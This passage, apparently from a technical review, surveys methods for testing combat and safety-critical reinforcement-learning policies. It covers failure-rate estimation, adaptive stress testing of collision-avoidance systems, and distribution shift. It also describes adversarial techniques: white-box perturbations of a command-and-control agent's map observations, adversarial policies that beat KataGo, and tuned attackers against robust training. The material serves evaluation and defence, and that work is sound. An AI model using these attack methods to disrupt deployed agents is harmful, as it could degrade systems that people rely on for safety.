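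A tester who made the sensor drop out in every run would need only 900 runs, but the estimate would leave out losses that occur with a working sensor. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting that omission. It is safer to report results separately for runs with and without a dropout. If 950 runs without a dropout produce no losses, the $3/n$ rule puts the loss rate in such runs below only about 0.3 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the tester again needs about 30,000 runs without a loss. Used this way, importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed only for failures that someone already suspects.

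### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that nobody has listed in advance. The policy or system under test stays fixed, while a second learner controls the disturbances around it, such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. At each step $t$ it chooses a disturbance $x_t$. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its goal as the most probable path that ends in a failure:

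$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \text{ is a failure}$$

The learner's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so an unusual disturbance earns a lower reward than an ordinary one. If the run ends without a failure, the learner also receives a penalty equal to how far it was from causing one, for example the closest distance between two aircraft. If the penalty is large enough, the learner first looks for any failure and then for a more probable one. Without the probability term, it could steer another aircraft into the one under test at the last moment, which would reveal little about the system.

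Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US aviation authority had supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so their learner chose only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. By replaying a sequence of seeds, the learner could return the simulation to an earlier moment and try a different continuation.

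The searches found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain sampling found none. In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the warning but before the pilot had responded, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In one three-aircraft case, the systems sent one another conflicting messages and all three aircraft received the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

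The learner found a near-collision in 18 of the 100 searches, but Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to one, and the learner then picked the pilots' manoeuvres to bring it about. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often near-collisions happen. For actual rates, they cite separate simulations. In a set of 75 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 3.6 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 4.4 for its predecessor, TCAS. The 82 unsuccessful searches don't show that their starting positions are safe, because the learner may have missed manoeuvres that lead to a near-collision.

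The method also gives each path a probability density, which was $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of the near-collisions. A tester can use these densities to compare similar paths, but a density is not the probability of failure. Calculating that probability would require integrating the density over all the paths that fail, including the many slight variations on this near-collision.

A differential version runs two systems in the same situations and looks for cases in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. A matching search found 39 on which only TCAS had one. The method would suit a combat policy that developers retrain regularly, since a new version with a higher win rate may still fail in situations that the old one handled well.

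Researchers have since applied the approach to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used for ACAS X and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the approach to the software that predicts an airliner's path, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes using it to assess ships' control systems.

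Because the learner searches for the single best path, it may keep finding the same kind of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) identifies this as the main drawback of such searches. A developer can fix the weakness and search again, but still won't know how much of the total risk the fix removed.

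### Learning which disturbances to simulate

Two groups have combined a learned search with the weights of importance sampling, so that the same runs find failures and estimate their probability. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, start from the ideal proposal. When each disturbance fully determines the next state, it is

$$q^*(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

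Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the normal probability of disturbance $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of eventual failure after that disturbance, and $V(s)$ is the average chance of failure from that state. A disturbance that doubles the chance of failure should therefore appear twice as often as normal. With this proposal every run would end in failure and carry the same weight, so the estimate would have no sampling error. But knowing $Q$ and $V$ would mean already knowing the failure rate, so the methods have to learn approximations.

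*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents accelerated policy evaluation, a method that updates its estimate of $V$ after every simulated step and then shifts the disturbances towards states where failure seems more likely. The researchers tested it on a policy in a small grid world. The policy, which had been trained with a deep Q-network, failed about 4 times in 1,000 because of moving lava. The method reached a stable estimate after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

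In a harder test, a car turned left across traffic at an intersection. The car followed a fixed rule, and the method controlled the other vehicle. With normal traffic, the true crash rate was 1.70 in a million. Xu and colleagues report that their estimate converged after about 1,000 episodes and that plain sampling might need 1,762,193. The larger figure is the number of episodes needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash, which the $3/n$ rule approximates. Measuring the rate to within 10 per cent by plain sampling would take about 59 million episodes.

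The new method was not very precise either. Its estimates over five repetitions averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so a single estimate could easily be wrong by more than the crash rate itself. That precision may be enough to distinguish a rate of a few in a million from one in a thousand, but not to compare two policies whose rates differ by half.

A method can find many failures and still estimate their probability badly. Xu and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the proposal to resemble the worst runs so far. It produced crashes even more often than their own method, but estimated a crash rate close to zero. They suspect that it concentrated on a few kinds of crash and ignored the rest.

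Corso and colleagues studied this problem with a pendulum that a simple controller is meant to keep upright despite random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right, and in the version with continuous pushes it falls in about 2 runs in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which plain sampling would produce one fall on average. The policy-gradient method learns from complete runs because the weight of a run depends on all of its steps. The value-based method learns $Q$. The table gives the average error over ten repetitions as a share of the true rate.

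| Method | One proposal | Two proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 103% | – |
| Cross-entropy | 52% | 25% |
| Policy-gradient | 51% | 10% |
| Value-based | 56% | 30% |

With a single proposal, the policy-gradient method tended to discover falls in only one direction and so reported about half the true rate. All ten repetitions were wrong by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. Adding a second proposal, which could specialise in the other direction, reduced the error to 10 per cent. The true rate was estimated from 5 million plain runs, in which about 98 falls would be expected, so it is also uncertain by about 10 per cent. Someone testing a combat policy would not know in advance how many kinds of failure the proposals would need to cover.

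The pendulum runs lasted only 20 steps, whereas an AlphaDogfight match could run to 15,000. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at every step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Small mismatches at each step multiply, because the weight of a run is the product of its step weights. If the step weights vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight of a run has a standard deviation of 0.47 after 20 steps and about 145 after 1,000. In the longer case, a few runs with very large weights would dominate the estimate. Corso and colleagues found that both of their methods failed when the learner had to choose many disturbances at once, and Delecki and colleagues add that the policy-gradient approach does not scale to long runs.

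Delecki and colleagues train a proposal distribution that depends on the current state, using near-failures as well as failures. They replace the sharp boundary between failures and near-failures with a gradual one, which guides the search before it finds its first failure. They report more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods on four test systems.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to military flying. One of its three test systems is a simulated F-16 that starts in a dive, with its exact starting state varied at random. An automatic system has to roll the wings level and pull the nose above the horizon before the aircraft hits the ground. Kruse and colleagues first train a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible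 mapping between the simulated outcomes and a simple bell-shaped distribution. They then search for failures in the simpler space, where separate groups of failures are easier to cover, and report better coverage and fewer wasted samples.

The flow needs its own training data, which in the same study was 100,000 runs for a simple robot and 500,000 for a racing car. Testers can reuse the trained flow when they change the definition of failure. However, the method defines the failure region from known examples or from limits that an engineer sets, so it can miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The flow may also misjudge how common the rarest outcomes are, which would make the estimate wrong.

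More recent work tries to concentrate computationally demanding simulations where they are most useful. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a faster approximation of the simulator to locate likely failures before running the full version. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with exploration to certify sets of starting states. For air combat, this could produce a statement such as "above this altitude and speed, the policy hits the ground in fewer than 1 run in 10,000", which would be more useful to a commander than an average failure rate over all starting states. The statement would still be statistical, since only the formal proofs discussed later can rule out a failure, and only under stated assumptions.

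### When an enemy chooses the situation

Every estimate of this kind depends on how often the simulator produces each situation. Civil aviation can base those frequencies on observation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes models of aircraft encounters that researchers built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models reproduce how aircraft fly near one another, including relationships such as higher speeds at higher altitudes. If the traffic doesn't change much, a failure rate calculated with these models should be a reasonable forecast.

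No comparable record exists of how a future enemy will fight, and an enemy who learns of a weakness will try to bring it about. If $P(s)$ is the frequency of situation $s$ and $L(s)$ is the chance that the policy loses in it, the overall loss rate is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,L(s)$$

Testing can estimate $L(s)$, but the enemy has a large influence on $P(s)$. In the earlier sensor example, without the attack from below, the loss rate was 1 in 10,000 because dropouts were rare. An enemy with an effective jammer could cause a dropout in every engagement. The loss rate would then be 1 in 10, a thousand times higher, even though the policy and the accuracy of the original estimate had not changed. The rate could be higher still, because an enemy who controls the jammer can attack at the moment the sensor fails, whereas random dropouts mostly occur at less dangerous times.

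Adaptive stress testing has the same limitation, since it favours paths that are probable under normal conditions. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. They reasonably treated these as extremely unlikely because airline pilots don't fly like that, but a fighter pilot might do it deliberately. When testing a combat policy, the reward should therefore not penalise unusual enemy manoeuvres, though it can still include the probabilities of engine faults or gusts. The extreme form of this approach is to use adversarial policies, which are opponents trained specifically to beat one fixed policy.

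A tester can still give a commander useful numbers by reporting the loss rate for each situation separately. In the sensor example, the policy loses 1 in 10 engagements with a dropout, so its overall loss rate is a tenth of the dropout rate. If intelligence officers expect jamming to succeed in 1 engagement in 50, the expected loss rate is 1 in 500. For the loss rate to stay below 1 in 10,000, dropouts would have to occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. Testing the policy alone cannot establish this, because the dropout rate depends on the sensor's resistance to jamming.

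## Tests with disturbed conditions, corrupted inputs and trained opponents

Testers can also keep a policy fixed, change one feature of an engagement by a known amount and measure how much worse the policy performs. Researchers call this change a perturbation. It may affect the physical conditions, the information the policy receives or the opponent. A policy is robust to a perturbation if it keeps most of its performance. Testers don't have to guess how often a situation will arise in war, but they can't use the result as a probability of failure.

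### Starting conditions and commands

Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021), in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, applied several perturbations to an agent that steers a simulated high-speed vehicle. The vehicle starts 30 kilometres up, flying at 3 kilometres a second, and has to reach level flight at 3 kilometres as quickly as possible. Once a second, the agent sets the angle of attack, the angle between the vehicle's nose and its direction of travel, to a value between −20 and 20 degrees. The researchers trained it with PPO for 500,000 episodes, varying the starting conditions at random. The trained agent's descent came close to the best path they could calculate.

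The agent tolerated only small departures from its training conditions. The researchers tested it on starting conditions drawn from outside the training range, in batches of 50. Every descent in a batch succeeded only when the altitude varied by no more than 5 per cent, or about 1.5 kilometres. Even then, by the $3/n$ rule, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent.

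Raz and colleagues then added random errors of up to 4 degrees to the agent's commands. They ran 1,000 trials and observed failures, but give no failure rate. They also tested the agent by giving the vehicle a sudden push. Moderate pushes in the first 20 seconds had no effect, but the agent could not recover from a push between 25 and 30 seconds. A test that applied pushes at random moments and reported only the average would have hidden this difference.

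Engineers can turn such results into requirements for other parts of the vehicle. If command errors of up to 4 degrees can make the descent fail, the lower-level control system has to follow the agent's commands more accurately than that, and tests with smaller errors would show how accurately. In their 2024 journal article, *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, Raz and colleagues also used Shapley values (explained in a later section) to see which inputs influenced the commands.

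### Unfamiliar terrain and weather

A larger change is to move the whole mission to a new place. This can cause distribution shift, which means that the situations in which a policy is used differ from those in its training. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) studied distribution shift in a simulation of aerial firefighting in *Brittle by Design?*. The agent's task resembles a commander's, since every ten minutes it assigns one of 17 tactics to each of ten aircraft, but a fire does not plan against the aircraft as an enemy would.

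The researchers trained three of these coordinators with PPO for 150,000 episodes each. One trained only on fires in Palisades, a coastal town in California, one only on fires in a mountainous part of the Pyrenees, and one on both places together. The researchers then tested all three on the same 1,000 fires in each place and another 1,000 on Salamis, a Greek island not used in training. The score for a mission starts at 1, falls with the damage and drops by a further 1 if the fire escapes from the map.

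| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Palisades coordinator contained 98.1 per cent of the fires in Palisades but only 6.2 per cent in the Pyrenees, where random tactics contained 5.5 per cent. On Salamis it scored lower than random tactics. The Pyrenees coordinator transferred much better, containing 95.5 per cent of the Palisades fires. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy for a coordinator to learn much there, since random tactics contain 87.9 per cent of its fires. A combat policy that trains mainly against weak opponents may have the same problem, which would not show in its high win rate during training.

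A policy can also specialise too narrowly within one place. Another Pyrenees coordinator, trained on fires that always started at the same point, scored 0.927 on that fire and −0.069 when the starting point varied.

Raising temperatures by 5 °C, drying the air and increasing wind by 20 per cent lowered the three trained coordinators' scores in Palisades from between 0.943 and 0.973 to between 0.326 and 0.380. They still did better than the fixed rule and random tactics, which fell to 0.148 and 0.116. These results support choosing a trained coordinator over either simpler method, but anyone deciding whether to send the aircraft would also need to consider how far the scores fell. In mild weather all five methods scored at least 0.995, so a test in those conditions could not have distinguished them.

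Çetinkaya and colleagues describe one training run for each coordinator, so the gap between 0.785 and 0.824 on Salamis may be due to chance variation between runs and does not show which kind of training is better in general. The Palisades coordinator's failure is much larger than this gap and appeared in both harder places.

### Corrupted observations

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) tested agents whose information an enemy had altered, whereas the firefighting coordinators always received accurate information. The study, by researchers at Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, uses StarCraft II to simulate two Army scenarios. In TigerClaw, an armoured Blue force must cross a dry riverbed at one of two usable points and defeat the defenders. In the National Training Center (NTC) scenario,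 Blue defends Fort Irwin against a Red attack. Red follows a fixed script in both scenarios.

The agent receives a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and 287 numbers that describe the units and the state of the game. It orders each group of units, such as tanks or aviation, to wait or to attack towards one of nine areas. The researchers trained agents with PPO and with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel.

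The simulated attacker can change the observations on their way to the agent and knows every parameter of its network, an assumption that security researchers call white-box access. It uses the parameters to calculate a small change that steers the agent away from the order it would otherwise prefer. If $s_i$ is one of the values in the true observation and $\tilde s_i$ is the value that the agent receives, the limit on the attacker is

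$$|\tilde s_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

A small $\epsilon$ keeps the altered map looking normal to a person checking it. Dabholkar and colleagues judged that 0.1 best balanced damage and concealment.

Each setting had 100 episodes. The median reward fell steeply at an $\epsilon$ of only 0.05 or 0.08 for the PPO agent in both scenarios and for the A3C agent in the NTC scenario. In TigerClaw, the PPO agent under attack sent troops to areas without enemies or moved them back and forth around one spot. Blue's aviation, which Blue needs to win, finished with 2 per cent of its health, and Red's finished with 77 per cent.

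In the NTC scenario, the agent normally pursued the attackers, but under attack it retreated to the bottom of the map. Blue's casualties rose only slightly because its units avoided the battle, but Red kept much more of its strength. A tester who counted only Blue's losses would have concluded that the attack did little harm.

The A3C agent in TigerClaw was an exception. Its reward fell much less, even with a larger $\epsilon$, but it had also earned much less than the PPO agent without any attack. To test whether the A3C algorithm explained this, the researchers stopped training a PPO agent after 1 million steps instead of about 40 million. This agent, whose reward was similar to the A3C agent's, resisted the attack similarly. Across 10,000 small random changes to one observation, both weak agents mostly gave the same order, whereas the fully trained agent changed its order more often.

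Dabholkar and colleagues propose that well-trained agents are easier to disrupt. Their evidence comes from one scenario, and a simpler explanation fits it too. An agent that has learned little pays little attention to the details of the map, so false details don't affect it much, but neither do true ones. Robustness scores can reward this. The study divides the average reward under attack, $R_a$, by the average reward without an attack, $R_b$, to get the relative reward:

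$$R_r = \frac{R_a}{R_b}$$

If an attack reduces a good agent's reward from 100 points to 50 and a poor agent's from 40 to 38, their relative rewards (reward under attack divided by normal reward) are 0.50 and 0.95. The poor agent looks far more robust by this measure, but the good one still does better under attack. A test report therefore needs each agent's rewards with and without the attack, as well as the ratio.

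The battles also do not show how ordinary sensor noise would affect the agents. The attacker calculated every change to do as much harm as possible, and the researchers did not run battles with random noise of the same size. Such noise would probably do less damage, because most of it would not push the agent towards a worse order. Comparing the two would show how much of the loss comes from the attacker's knowledge of the network.

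When the changes were small, altering the map image alone did nearly as much damage as altering the whole observation, while altering only the 287 numbers did little. An armed force with a similar agent might therefore protect the source of the map first.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with cooperating agents in four simulations: robot hands, small drones, traffic signals and a power grid. They disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the physical environment. Policies that coped well with one of these disturbances often coped badly with another. Resistance to a small disturbance of every agent also did not predict resistance to a large disturbance of just one. Agents that performed well under normal conditions tended to cope better with mild disturbances,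 but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. None of the simulations involved combat, but the results suggest testing a team of aircraft separately against jamming of the whole formation and the loss of one pilot's data link.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

An enemy who cannot alter the policy's data can still choose how to fight. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $U(\mu,\pi)$ be the expected return of an opponent $\mu$ who fights a fixed policy $\pi$. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, define a best response as any policy that maximises this return:

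$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\mu} U(\mu,\pi)$$

Exploitability is the amount by which a best response does better than an opponent would do if both sides played perfectly:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\mu} U(\mu,\pi) - v$$

Here $v$ is the opponent's return under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win every round by choosing paper. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

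Wargames are too large for anyone to calculate a best response to a policy, so researchers freeze the policy and use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy against it. Red Force Response works in much the same way, but it targets a commander's plan. If the adversarial policy wins far more often than an ordinary opponent, the frozen policy has a weakness. If it doesn't, a different or longer training run might still find one, so the test gives only a lower limit on exploitability.

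In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, the robot under test has to cross a finish line while its opponent tries to stop it. An ordinary opponent won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial policy won 86 per cent without standing up. Its odd movements gave the victim's network inputs unlike those in its training, and the victim then moved badly. The adversarial policy did not physically block the victim any better than an ordinary opponent. A tournament among normally trained robots would probably not include an opponent that lies on the ground, so its win rates would not show this weakness.

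The Go program KataGo is a harder target, because it plays better than any human and searches ahead before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversarial policies that won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well in general. The most successful one exploited KataGo's misjudgement of stones that form a closed loop. It could still win when KataGo searched more deeply, examining up to 10 million positions per move. Other strong Go programs were also vulnerable.

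KataGo still had a serious weakness after far more training than any combat policy described so far, in a game with fixed rules, complete information and no simulator that might differ from reality. Self-play had made it very strong against the kinds of opponents that self-play produces, but none of them played in this way. A high win rate against pilots or other agents is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform against an enemy who has studied it. The Go results don't show how large a particular combat policy's weaknesses are, and measuring them requires testing that policy.

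### How realistic the attackers are

The attacker in the StarCraft tests knows the agent's parameters and can change every pixel of its map. Critics can object that no real enemy would have these advantages. An enemy would need both a copy of the network and access to the data link, and with that access might prefer to cut the link or insert false orders. Dabholkar and colleagues present the attack as a consequence of compromised sensors, and their results are most relevant to systems whose data an enemy can reach.

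The objection is weaker against adversarial policies. Gleave and colleagues' robot affects its victim only by moving in the same simulated space, as any opponent can. In Go, one of the researchers learned the method by studying the adversarial program's games, then beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A skilled player could thus exploit a weakness that had taken a great deal of computation to find. In war, an enemy could likewise search for a weakness in a laboratory beforehand and teach its pilots a manoeuvre that exploits it.

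The enemy would still need a copy or imitation of the policy to practise against. KataGo is free to download, whereas an armed force would keep its combat policy secret. But a captured drone could contain the network, and the enemy might also train an imitation from recordings of many engagements. The Go results show only that separately developed programs can share a weakness, so further tests are needed to find out how well a weakness found in an imitation would carry over to the original.

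Simulator errors also limit these tests. An adversarial policy can learn to win by exploiting errors in the physics or the map, such as the flaw that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain in Goecks and colleagues' early experiments. Before a developer changes the policy under test, someone has to check that a real aircraft or vehicle could carry out the winning tactic.

Testing against a very powerful attacker also saves work when the policy survives. If an attacker that knows all the policy's parameters can do little harm, one that uses the same methods with less knowledge is unlikely to do more. If the attack succeeds, testers can take away the attacker's advantages one at a time, for example by hiding the parameters, limiting it to a few hundred practice fights or making it act on noisy sensor data. By finding the point at which the attack stops working, they learn what a commander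 has to keep secret.

### Training policies to resist disturbance

The simplest remedy is to vary the training more. The firefighting coordinator that trained in two places at once matched each specialist in that specialist's area and scored highest on the unseen island, without needing extra episodes. Its average score over the two training places was 0.495. When Çetinkaya and colleagues instead spent the first half of the training on Palisades and the second half on the Pyrenees, the average was 0.467. They suspect that the coordinator partly forgot Palisades.

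Ordinary training settings can also affect robustness. Li and colleagues found that robustness kept changing after normal performance had levelled off, so the last version of a policy was often not the most robust. They saved the version with the best combined results under normal and disturbed conditions. With the best settings for each task, robustness improved by an average of 35 per cent. Developers can do this with existing algorithms and little extra effort, but they need to test for robustness during training and keep other disturbances for the final evaluation.

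Varied training covers only the conditions that its designers think of. Adversarial training adds an opponent that looks for others. If $U_\pi$ is the policy's own expected return, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} U_\pi(\pi,\mu)$$

The opponent learns to lower the policy's return while the policy learns to withstand it, and each keeps adapting to the other. In principle, this leads to a policy that does as well as possible against its worst-case opponent. In practice, neither side finds its optimum, and the policy may learn to stop only the attacks it has seen.

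After the first adversarial policy against KataGo became public, its developers began some of its self-play games from positions with the dangerous loops. These games eventually made up a few tenths of a per cent of the total. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. However, when researchers trained that adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games against a KataGo network from May 2023. A network from May 2024 had more than twice as much of the defensive training, but a new adversary won 56 per cent of its games against it. These attacks still used loops, and a human expert could reproduce them.

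The test against the old attack made the new networks look more robust than they were. A developer who repairs a combat policy should therefore train a new opponent against the repaired version, not just replay the one that exposed the fault. The two percentages aren't evidence that KataGo became weaker, because they come from different adversaries and search settings.

Training against many opponents makes it harder for a policy to specialise against one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that varies the opponent and the environment together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of environments in which the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below what seems achievable. Training then concentrates on these pairs. In two simple games, a laser-tag contest and a car race, the pair with the highest regret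 could differ from the pairing of the opponent and environment that were each hardest on average. A tester who searches for the most dangerous enemy and the worst ground separately may therefore miss the most dangerous combination.

Samvelyan also used regret to examine a finished policy. MADRID, a search method for simulated football, divides the pitch into 160 areas and looks for a situation in each where TiZero, a strong trained policy, does much worse than a reference policy. This produces a map of weaknesses instead of a single worst case. Comparing TiZero with a reference policy filters out situations in which any policy would lose. A similar map for air combat could show the altitudes and angles at which a policy loses a fight that another policy would win.

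Opponents of this kind suit zero-sum fights. Lauffer and colleagues point out that within a team, self-play steers agents away from one another's weaknesses, because both do worse when the task fails. Agents that have trained only together may then work badly with a new partner. Training with a hostile partner doesn't solve this, because the partner can sabotage the task. For example, a simulated wingman could ram its leader every time, and the leader would learn nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict the partner to policies that are a best response to some possible teammate. A wingman could then follow an unexpected plan, but the plan would have to make sense with some leader. They report more robust agents in several cooperative games, none of them military.

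### Choosing attackers and reporting the worst results

Every test with a trained attacker depends on how well the attacker learned. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied this in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, using agents that control simulated walking robots. As in the StarCraft tests, the attackers alter the agent's observations within a fixed limit. How well they learn to do this depends on settings such as the learning rate.

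Andam and colleagues tested policies from six robust training methods, each against 432 attackers of one type that differed only in their settings. For each policy, they listed the strongest 5 per cent of attackers. The lists overlapped very little, so settings that produced a dangerous attacker against one policy often produced a harmless one against another. A tester who tries only a few attackers can mistake a poor choice of settings for a robust policy. They then used 2,328 attackers of three types against each policy, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

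The table gives their results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Each attack column shows the robot's lowest return against any attacker of that type.

| Training method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
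| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

Which defense ranks first depends on the attacker used in the test. PA-ATLA was first by a wide margin against SA-RL attackers, but Advis was well ahead against Robust SARSA. PA-ATLA trains its policies against PA-AD attackers, and it withstood these much better than it withstood Robust SARSA. KataGo's repairs showed the same pattern. WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack, although it was designed to improve worst-case performance.

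Advis is Andam and colleagues' own method, and it had the highest worst-case return on all three robots in their main tests. Its lead over PA-ATLA on this robot is uncertain, because the two methods' lowest returns both have standard deviations above 1,200. The researchers also used the full set of attackers to choose each method's final settings, so the scores don't measure how the policies would do against attackers not used in that choice. The tests provide stronger evidence that rankings depend on the attacker than they do for any one ranking.

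Averages over many attackers bring back a problem that average win rates also have. Andam and colleagues show a policy that came first by mean and median return even though some attackers made it fail completely. They recommend reporting the lowest return together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of results. With the results of $n$ attackers in order from the lowest, $R_{(1)}$, to the highest, and a fraction $\alpha$ that covers $k = \alpha n$ of them, it is

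$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}$$

Two hypothetical policies that each face 100 opponents illustrate the effect. Policy X wins 90 per cent of its fights against each of 95 opponents and 10 per cent against each of the other five. Policy Y wins 80 per cent against every opponent.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Median win rate | 90% | 80% |
| Mean win rate | 86% | 80% |
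| Average over the worst 10% of opponents | 50% | 80% |
| Average over the worst 5% of opponents | 10% | 80% |

X is better if opponents come at random from this list, and Y is better if the enemy can find out which five to imitate. The best fraction to report therefore depends on how much an enemy is likely to know. For Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg over the worst 2 per cent or fewer of attackers, and SA-Reg did better over larger fractions, so reporting only one value of $\alpha$ would have hidden the trade-off.

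A worst-fraction score can still mislead if the list of attackers is poor. If testers add 100 more ordinary opponents to the example, the worst 5 per cent contains ten opponents, five of them easy to beat. X's score rises from 10 to 50 per cent although the policy has not changed. Adding weak attackers does not raise the lowest single result, but chance affects that result more. Among thousands of attackers, the one that produced the lowest measured result probably had some luck. Testers can correct for this by running the strongest few attackers again in new fights and reporting only the second set of results.

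Testing the six methods this thoroughly took Andam and colleagues about 8,292 processor-hours for each robot, and a combat simulation with several aircraft would usually run more slowly. A smaller search may be enough for early development. When the team tried 7 to 56 randomly chosen settings for one type of attacker, the larger searches produced attackers almost as strong as the strongest from the full search, but no search produced a stronger one.

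## What can be proved about a policy and what can be limited while it runs

Even a search with thousands of attackers tries only a finite number of inputs, and a policy may fail on one that the search did not try. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, which can contain infinitely many. A program called a verifier produces the proof by working with whole ranges of values instead of running the network on one input at a time. Where no proof is possible, engineers can add run-time assurance, a simpler system that overrides the policy before it breaks a safety limit.

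### Bounds for a small network

Suppose a tiny network steers an aircraft away from traffic. The input $a$ measures how close the nearest aircraft on the left is, and $b$ does the same for the right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive output means a right turn:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. An engineer wants to prove that the aircraft turns right whenever $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ is between 0 and 0.2. Interval bounds carry these ranges through the network:

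1. $2a-b$ lies between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, and ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
2. $b-a$ lies between −0.6 and −0.2, so ReLU turns every value into 0.
3. $y$ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the command is always positive.

The same claim fails over the whole unit square, where both inputs range from 0 to 1, because the output is −1 when $a=0$ and $b=1$. This counterexample does not show a fault in the network, because the aircraft should turn left when traffic is close on the right and there is none on the left.

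Interval bounds are often too loose. If the second term were $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, the output in the original region would equal $a$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval bounds would put it between 0 and 1, because they are computed as if $a$ could take different values in the two terms. A lower bound of 0 does not prove that the command is positive. Splitting the region at $a=0.5$ raises the lower bounds to 0.1 and 0.2 in the two halves, which proves that the command is positive throughout the region.

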